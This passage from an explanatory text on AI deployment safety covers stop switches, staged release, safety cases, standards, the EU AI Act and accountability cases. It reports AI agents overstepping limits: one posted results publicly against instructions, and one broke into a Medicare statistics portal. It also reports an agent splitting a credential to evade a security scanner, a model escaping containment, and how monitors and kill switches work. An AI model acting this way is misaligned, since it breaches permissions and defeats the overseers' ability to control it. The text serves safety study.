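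The company also built Control Room, a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay arises because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

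The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so most of the delay can come before it. With the alert times of 20 September, a run could still continue for nearly 19 minutes, or longer if staff hesitated. That would be far better than more than two and a half hours. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the commitments that companies share. September's failure shows why companies should test the switch as well as write the policy.

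Refusing every request is sensible when an AI system in a laboratory develops a fault, because stopping it mostly just delays work. A hospital that shut off its sepsis alerts after a fault could harm a patient, so it would need a fallback, such as the previous model or more frequent checks by nurses.

### What agents change

Restoring an old version stops new mistakes but does not undo an agent's past actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent that was told to post the results of a programming contest only to the company's Slack but published them on GitHub, a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did little damage, but the same mistake with confidential data could have been serious. Deployers need to control irreversible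 actions in advance, for instance by saving emails as drafts or holding payments for an hour.

Long tasks also make monitoring harder, because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even if each step looks acceptable. The same agent split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

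The company replayed a small set of earlier cases, and the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. The company judged everything they missed to be low in severity and restored limited access. The replays are modest evidence, since the agent does not always misbehave the same way twice. Still, a limited release had exposed faults that earlier tests missed, before the agent reached the public.

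Deployers often cannot control when the model inside their agent changes. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. A firm whose staff used ChatGPT to draft customer advice would have had a different system by the weekend, with nothing in its own change records to explain why the advice had changed.

If a supplier offers fixed versions, a deployer can stay on one, test the next one on its own cases and then switch. This works until the supplier retires the old version. If the supplier does not offer fixed versions, the deployer can run the same test questions every day and look for changes in the answers, though this reveals an update only after it has happened.

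A contract could require notice of changes and continued access to the old model. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) points to research on contracts that cover the quality of a machine learning service in more detail than ordinary service agreements. A small firm may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

### The cost of caution

All of this takes money and time. OpenAI says that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and that its security work has seriously delayed research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the total. At a smaller developer, a European laboratory that Scaramuzza studied, testing a chatbot repeatedly took considerable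 skill and money, and it remained unclear when the chatbot's performance was good enough.

For a small deployer, the bigger problem with staged release may be how long it takes. If a hospital admits 200 patients a day and uses a new model for 5 per cent of them, it gathers 10 cases a day. By the 3/p rule, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, or 300 days. During that time, the hospital uses the old model for the other 95 per cent of patients, even if the new one is better.

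A uniform rule requiring slow releases is hard to defend, but deployers can match their caution to the possible harm. A film recommender can go to everyone at once if its operators would notice a fault quickly and could reverse the change in minutes. An urgent security fix may also need to reach all users immediately. An agent that makes payments should be released slowly, even if the delay has considerable drawbacks, because its mistakes are hard to reverse. Haste can also cause delays. In mid-August 2026, six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

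## Safety cases and technical standards

Staged releases and rollback limit the damage a bad system can do, but someone still has to decide whether a system is fit to release. By then a hospital may have test results, a hazard analysis and a monitoring plan, but no document explaining why these justify releasing the system. In several dangerous industries, engineers write that explanation as a safety case. Technical standards specify which checks providers and inspectors should make and how to make them.

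### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim is that the system is safe enough, and it depends on smaller claims that must also be true. The evidence might be test results, inspection records or proofs. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to each smaller claim, and the smaller claims together to the top claim.

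Safety cases sometimes omit the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a published framework for AI in which evidence alone supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Regulations made in 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people, have required operators of offshore oil and gas installations to write them too. Regulators in these industries set a goal and leave the operator to argue how it will reach it. This approach suits new technology, for which nobody can yet write detailed rules, but it only works if the regulator can tell a good argument from a bad one.

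British regulators usually take "acceptably safe" to mean that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The organisation must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Someone must then take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

### A safety case for an X-ray queue

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. A radiologist still reads every image, but the tool sets the order. The hazard is that the tool places an urgent image, such as one showing a collapsed lung, near the bottom of the queue.

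The hospital's top claim is that, with the tool in use, patients with urgent findings do not wait dangerously long for a radiologist. Its doctors define this as at least 90 per cent of urgent X-rays read within an hour and all of them within four hours. Four sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool puts at least 90 per cent of urgent X-rays in the first group | In a test on the hospital's past X-rays, it put 190 of 200 urgent images (95 per cent) there |
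| Radiologists read the whole first group within an hour | Reading times from a four-week trial |
| No X-ray waits more than four hours | Tests of a timer that moves any image to the front after three hours, and waiting times from the trial |
| If the tool stops working, staff notice and read images in order of arrival | A drill in which engineers switched the tool off without warning |

The argument is that an urgent X-ray can wait too long only if the tool ranks it low, the radiologists are slow, or the tool breaks down. If the first two sub-claims hold, the one-hour target is met. The timer limits the delay when the tool ranks an image wrongly, and the drill addresses breakdowns. Anyone who disagrees can say which step they think is wrong.

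A radiographer who reads the case asks where the 200 images came from. They all came from the fixed machines in the X-ray department. Patients who are too ill to leave their beds have X-rays on portable machines, which produce different-looking images, and these account for 30 per cent of urgent X-rays. The team tests the tool on 40 urgent images from portable machines, and it puts only 24 of them (60 per cent) in the first group. The figure for the whole hospital is therefore:

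0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%

The first sub-claim is false, so the case no longer supports the top claim, even though all the original evidence was accurate. The hospital could put every portable X-ray straight into the first group. But that would make the group larger, so the team would need new evidence that radiologists can still read it within an hour.

### The AMLAS method

Ideally, someone would have asked about portable machines before the model was trained. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York in which a team builds the safety case for a learned component alongside the component itself. It has six stages, and each ends with a written part of the argument. For the X-ray tool, they would go roughly like this:

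1. **Scoping.** The team starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which ones the model must meet. The timer deals with some of the risk, so the model has less to prove.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into targets that it can measure on a model, such as the share of urgent images in the first group for each type of machine.
3. **Data management.** The team specifies what the data must contain, including images from portable machines, then collects the data and checks it.
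4. **Model learning.** Developers train the model, test it as they go and record their choices.
5. **Model verification.** Testers check the model against the targets, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers connect the model to the hospital's software and test them together.

The team can go back to any stage. If the model misses urgent images from portable machines during verification, the team may need to collect more data or reconsider the targets.

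The second stage is easy to get wrong. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must locate pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around each pedestrian be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person. If such a translation is wrong, all the later stages will test the model against the wrong requirement, much as American hospitals relied on accurate predictions of cost when they needed predictions of illness.

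*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence, which is a lot of work for one component. AMLAS also assumes that someone else has correctly set the safety requirements for the whole system.

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, where the rewards affect which situations the model encounters during training, so the data and learning stages are hard to separate. The paper demonstrates the adapted method on a delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, with a physical robot planned as the next step. The delivery vehicle is far simpler than an agent that can use a company's email and payment software.

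### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed only the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that a competent one would have found the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

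Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. If they were asked to show that it is dangerous, they would look for different evidence and interpret it differently. Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases", but the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea, as Feakins and colleagues note.

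Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, keep the safety case in their method, Assurance 2.0, but require its writers to search actively for "defeaters". A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it, and the question about portable machines is one example. The writers record each defeater with their answer to it, so that a reviewer can see what they considered.

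They also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. In the X-ray case, the tool would have done equally well on the 200 images from fixed machines whether or not it worked on portable ones, so that test could not settle the doubt about portable machines. If the team had tested 40 portable images and the tool had put at least 34 in the first group, that would have been strong evidence that it worked on them. A tool with a true rate of 60 per cent would have less than one chance in 1,000 of reaching 34, while a tool with a rate of 95 per cent would almost certainly reach it.

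Recording doubts is a good answer to the complaint that safety cases encourage one-sided arguments, although authors can record only the doubts that occur to them or their reviewers. It is a weaker answer to the failure of the Nimrod safety case. The contractor's own records showed that many hazards were unresolved, and the people who approved the safety case did not insist that they be dealt with. A better method would have helped only if a reviewer had been willing and able to refuse approval.

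### How frontier developers use safety cases

Since 2024, safety cases have attracted a lot of interest from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety framework is a policy for the whole company, while a safety case assesses a particular system, so a developer can use the case to show how it followed its own policy.

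The UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of possible safety cases. In one, the developer argues that a model is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack even if someone asks it to. OpenAI can no longer make this argument for its strongest models, which broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In another, the developer argues that safeguards would keep a model under control. This requires much more evidence, because the developer has to show that the safeguards work against a capable model.

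Feakins and colleagues accept that this work has been influential but object that most of it covers only the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design. Good test results, for instance on bird strikes, are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe. Similarly, a developer that finds nothing wrong with a finished model has not explained which decisions during training made it safe.

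OpenAI partly met this objection six months later, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It had paused training at the time, after a model escaped containment. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

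The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes OpenAI's safety case procedure for training runs. The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it, and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must immediately start a plan to pause all affected training.

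The dissent report is meant to counter confirmation bias, and it resembles the risk case that Haddon-Cave wanted. Its value depends on whether the writer really disagrees, as with any appointed devil's advocate. The veto gives reviewers a power to refuse that reviewers of the Nimrod case lacked in practice. But everyone who holds it works for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a run stops. Auditors can check the case but have no veto. The procedure is too new for anyone to know whether dissent reports change decisions.

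### Standards for organisations and for products

Developers that write safety cases for frontier models also have few outside standards to measure those cases against. Car makers can use the integrity levels in ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, to decide how rigorous their work on a component must be. Frontier developers set their own levels for dangerous capabilities.

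Some AI standards concern how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. An auditor can certify that a company is running a system that meets these requirements, but a certified company could still sell an X-ray tool that fails on portable machines.

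The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, gives similar advice under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary, and NIST does not issue certificates for it, so a company can only say that it follows the framework. Such claims can be loose. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001, which does not mean that the company meets them.

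Khlaaf warns that people often confuse managing an organisation's risks with assessing the risks of a system. Risk management is a continuous process across the organisation, and assessing a single system is only one part of it.

Other standards apply to individual products. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must cover. The maker chooses the design and must justify what counts as safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data, training and verification of learned components. A certificate under either would mean that an assessor had examined the argument and evidence for a particular product and found that they met the standard. Such a certificate is much more useful to a buyer than one for the company, but it does not guarantee a crash rate, and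 a major software update may make it out of date.

Organisational standards are still useful. A product certificate covers one version, while a company with good change control is more likely to notice when the next version is worse. A hospital buying the X-ray tool should ideally ask for both kinds of certificate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

These standards are mostly voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act gives some standards legal weight. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate fake nude images of real people. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to disclose that they are AI, and most other systems face few or no new duties. General-purpose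 models have separate rules.

A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit or public benefits. Annex I covers products that already have their own European safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. AI is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The X-ray tool would probably be high-risk as a medical device, and a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would fall under Annex III.

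Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. The last column gives examples of how an inspector might check the X-ray tool:

| Article | What it requires | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | The provider finds and reduces foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Look for urgent images with a low ranking in the risk analysis |
| 10. Data | The data are relevant and sufficiently representative | Count the images from portable machines |
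| 11. Technical documentation | The provider documents the system before selling it | Match the documents to the version in use |
| 12. Record-keeping | The system automatically logs events | Trace one past ranking to its time and model version |
| 13. Information for deployers | Instructions explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Find the list of permitted X-ray machines |
| 14. Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Ask a radiologist to move an image up the queue |
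| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system achieves an appropriate level of each | Measure the share of urgent images in the first group for each machine type |

The Act's other provisions include rules on using sensitive data to detect bias and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Most providers of Annex III systems can assess their own compliance. Outside assessors currently have a role only for the biometric systems in that annex, such as face recognition.

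### How a standard becomes a legal check

The Act does not define an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so providers could read Article 15 differently without knowing whether an inspector would agree. Harmonised standards are meant to fill this gap by specifying, for example, how a provider should choose a measure of accuracy, test against it and report the result.

The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has worked on AI since 2021 and includes experts from industry, universities and other parts of society. Commission officials attend some of its meetings as observers but do not draft the text. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if it passes, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clause of the standard covers which legal requirement.

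Citation creates a presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the standard, authorities must presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but then they must show compliance another way. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does not create this presumption.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The first standard in support of the Act was EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. As of October 2026, it was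 the only harmonised standard cited for the Act.

The Commission could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because its aims and definitions differ from those of the Act. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the two. Article 17 requires procedures for reporting serious incidents and for communicating with authorities, and ISO/IEC 42001 provides neither. The standard also lets organisations choose which data controls to apply. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the draft of EN 18286 turned Article 17 into specific controls that organisations can apply and auditors can check.

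However, EN 18286 covers how a provider manages its work. It can require the maker of the X-ray tool to have a procedure for testing accuracy, but it does not specify how accurate the tool must be or which machines to test. The standards that would do so were still missing in October 2026.

### The missed deadlines and the delay

The Commission's original request, made in 2023, gave the standards bodies until 30 April 2025, but EN 18286 appeared more than 14 months after that deadline. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed for them. Several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules.

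The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date moved by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

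Legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. Without standards or guidance, companies would have to work out for themselves what the rules meant, and might have to redo expensive work when the standards arrived. Without national authorities, some countries would have nobody to enforce the rules, and countries might interpret them differently. These are serious problems, particularly for small firms without large legal departments.

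The delay makes people wait longer for protection, which matters more for some systems than for others. The X-ray tool must already comply with European medical device law, so patients have some protection in the meantime. No comparable safety law requires checks before an employer uses software to sort job applications, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

The delay also extends an exemption for existing systems. If a provider sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling units of the same type under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would bring the system under the new rules.

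Some critics think the delay does not go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

The benefit of the extra time will depend largely on whether the standards bodies finish their work before the rules apply. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law sets fixed dates. The deadline is now firm, but if the remaining standards are late again, providers will face the same uncertainty in December 2027.

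The case for delay is strongest for requirements such as accuracy and robustness, because providers need to know which tests will count. It is much weaker for logging and technical documentation. A company can record which version of its model produced a ranking without a European standard, so the EU could have let the logging and documentation duties start on time.

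## Accountability

A hospital can record which version of its model produced each ranking, but the record does little for patients unless someone has to answer for what it contains. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Under this widely used definition, the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

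The forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or a manager. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but they have to be a real possibility. A company is not accountable in this sense if it explains itself only when it chooses to, and only to people who cannot demand further answers.

### The Medicare breach

In a June 2026 test, OpenAI asked an unreleased agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least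 29 days after its staff knew.

It did so by emailing an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Government staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

On 6 October, a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He said the company had delayed because it wanted more of the facts first, and admitted that its response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

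The hearing included an explanation, questions and a judgement, which are most of what Bovens requires, but formal consequences are still uncertain. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies, but the Prime Minister did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. The process also depended on OpenAI reporting the breach itself. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email.

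### Cause, liability and openness

Accountability is different from causal responsibility, though the two are easily confused. The agent caused the Medicare breach, but it would not have been useful to the committee as a witness. Kwon answered for the company, whether or not he had any part in the test.

Legal liability can also exist without accountability. In 2020, the Australian government settled a class action over Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare payments. It agreed to refunds and A$112 million in compensation without admitting liability. Ministers and officials explained themselves under questioning only later, at a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses. OpenAI was in the reverse position in October 2026, when it had to explain itself although no court had found it liable for anything.

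Transparency gives a forum information, but the forum still has to use it. According to *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026), the information audits produce does not guarantee accountability, because forums must understand it and act on it. A hospital could publish its false sepsis alerts every month without having to answer to anyone with the power to demand an explanation. Conversely, a spy agency may have to answer to a parliamentary committee even if the committee meets behind closed doors.

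### The argument for an accountability gap

Some philosophers argue that AI systems will cause harms for which nobody can fairly answer. The argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if that person could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. So many people contribute to an AI system that often none of them meets this condition alone.
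3. Training produces behaviour that nobody chose and that the developers may have been unable to predict.
4. The operator who is present when the harm occurs often lacks the time, information or authority to stop it.

The second premise is the "problem of many hands", a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. She argued that large teams build software and reuse other people's code, so a search for the one person at fault may find nobody. She also warned that people blame the computer to avoid further questions. The third premise is closer to Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that the makers of learning machines lose the control that their responsibility depends on.

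The usual objection to the claim that nobody is responsible for an AI system's unpredictable errors is that an organisation chose to deploy the system. A bank may not have chosen a particular bad decision by its lending model, but it chose to let a model with unpredictable errors decide on loans. On this view, being unable to predict which decisions would be wrong does not excuse the bank, because it could have tested the model for longer, limited its use or kept the old procedure.

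This is a strong objection, because the first premise is about whether individuals deserve blame. Bovens's definition requires only that an actor explain its conduct and face possible consequences. An organisation can do both, even if each employee contributed only a little.

Some of the gap remains, though. Two organisations that each made a choice may blame each other, as Epic and a hospital could over the sepsis model. An organisation may have kept no records to explain its decisions, or the people harmed may have no forum for their complaints. Better rules and records can address all of these problems, so the gap looks more like a failure of institutions than an unavoidable result of machine learning.

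### Moral crumple zones

The fourth premise has a practical consequence that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Many accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes. She points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them at the worst moment. The operator in the Uber crash later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges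 against the company.

Some operators are careless and deserve blame for the harm they cause. A useful test is whether an ordinary, attentive person with the same information and the same few seconds to decide could have prevented the harm. By that test, disciplining a bank employee who clicks yes to 200 payment requests a day would not correct the real fault.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that a government can create an accountability gap without machine learning. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the government claimed that the person owed money.

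Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 per fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the calculated overpayment is (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 per fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$2,275, none of which the student owes. To have the debt cancelled, the student has to find payslips that may be years old.

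Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised about A$1.7 billion of unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income. Anyone could have understood that rule, so opacity was not the problem. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

There were also forums for holding the department to account. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings for the individuals concerned, did not appeal to a level where the decisions would be published, and kept sending the same demands to everyone else. The tribunal could question and judge the department, but its rulings had almost no consequences beyond each case.

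Accountability came only years after the scheme had ended. The royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". A later inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but those who had already left could not be penalised.

### The airline's chatbot

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. This contradicted another page of the website, and Air Canada refused the refund.

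Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

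Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but this did not affect the outcome. The objection to the accountability gap holds here because a single organisation chose to deploy the chatbot and dealt directly with the customer. However, the decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. A customer without one would have had to rely on the airline's records.

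### Workday and the employers

Accountability is harder to assign in *Mobley v. Workday* because the case involves a supplier and hundreds of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination, and the company replied that it only sells software.

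In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) states that American discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and that employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday. This reasoning applies whether the delegate is a person or a program.

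Lin had described a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers. A supplier secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing. The employers do not intend to discriminate, so if the supplier is not liable either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The order closes this accountability gap between the two organisations by treating the supplier as an agent.

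Workday, the software supplier, may be accountable for what its own AI does, while employers are accountable for the screening criteria they set. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the court compared some screening to using a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent.

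The applicants have struggled to get evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so legal privilege protected both. She also refused to order the release of employers' applicant data, because the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled it. The court considered the applicant data again in July and again refused to order its release.

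On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up a group claim for age discrimination that over 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider class actions that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Workday also says that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

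The comparison proves little either way, because most applicants for any job hear nothing or get a rejection. The court would need to compare rejection rates by age with the features on and off. Workday's other point is more serious for the applicants, because someone who receives only a rejection email cannot tell whether software ranked the application. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

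### Named owners

Before anything goes wrong, an organisation can prevent some of this confusion by naming one person to answer for each system. British banking has worked this way since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

The owner needs the power to delay a release or switch the system off. Without that power, the named owner becomes another person blamed for failures they could not prevent. Where a supplier and a deployer share a system, each needs an owner, and their contract should specify which decisions each one makes.

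### A log entry that outsiders can use

The owner also needs enough information to account for the system. Joshua Kroll argued in 2021 that accountability requires understanding what a system does, how people created it and why. In practice, according to Scaramuzza's summary, this means documenting design decisions, data sources and choices of algorithm. This is traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back to the decisions, data, versions and people behind it.

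Suppose an employer uses bought-in software to rank job applications, and its log contains this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 48213, received 3 March 2027 at 23:10 |
| Inputs | Stored copies of the CV and of version 4 of the job advert |
| Model | Supplier's ranking model 3.2, with a link to its test records |
| Output | Score of 57 out of 100 |
| Setting | Reject below 60; raised from 50 on 1 March by the head of recruitment to reduce the number of interviews |
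| Action | Software sent a rejection at 23:52; no employee opened the application |
| Requirement | R12: a recruiter reads every application that meets all the essential criteria |
| Owners | Supplier's product manager for the model; head of recruitment for the setting |
| Appeal | Review by a recruiter, on request, until 2 April |
| Seal | Hash of the previous entry |

An employment tribunal could run model 3.2 on the stored CV and check that it gives 57. It could also see that the same application would have passed a week earlier, and who made the change that led to its rejection. If the CV meets all the essential criteria, the automatic rejection broke requirement R12. The supplier's model may still have worked as designed. The employer would then have to explain why it allowed automatic rejections that its own policy ruled out.

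This entry would settle whether software scored the applicant, which is in dispute for thousands of people in the Workday case. It would not be enough to show discrimination, which requires comparing many applicants.

The last field makes tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and changing even one character produces a completely different string. Each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the hash before it:

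hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes the score in entry 100, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 101. The employer could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. Even then, the chain cannot show that an entry was false from the start or that the software failed to log an event.

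Agents need longer records, including every instruction they read and every command they gave. A language model may also answer differently if rerun, so the log has to include the actual output.

Organisations also have to review their logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and Information Age reports that the company now spends over US$500,000 a day reviewing such records. Storing logs for a long time creates a privacy risk, but deleting them too soon can cause a legal claim to fail for lack of evidence. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, whereas Mobley's lawsuit covers applications going back to 2017.

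### Appeal and redress

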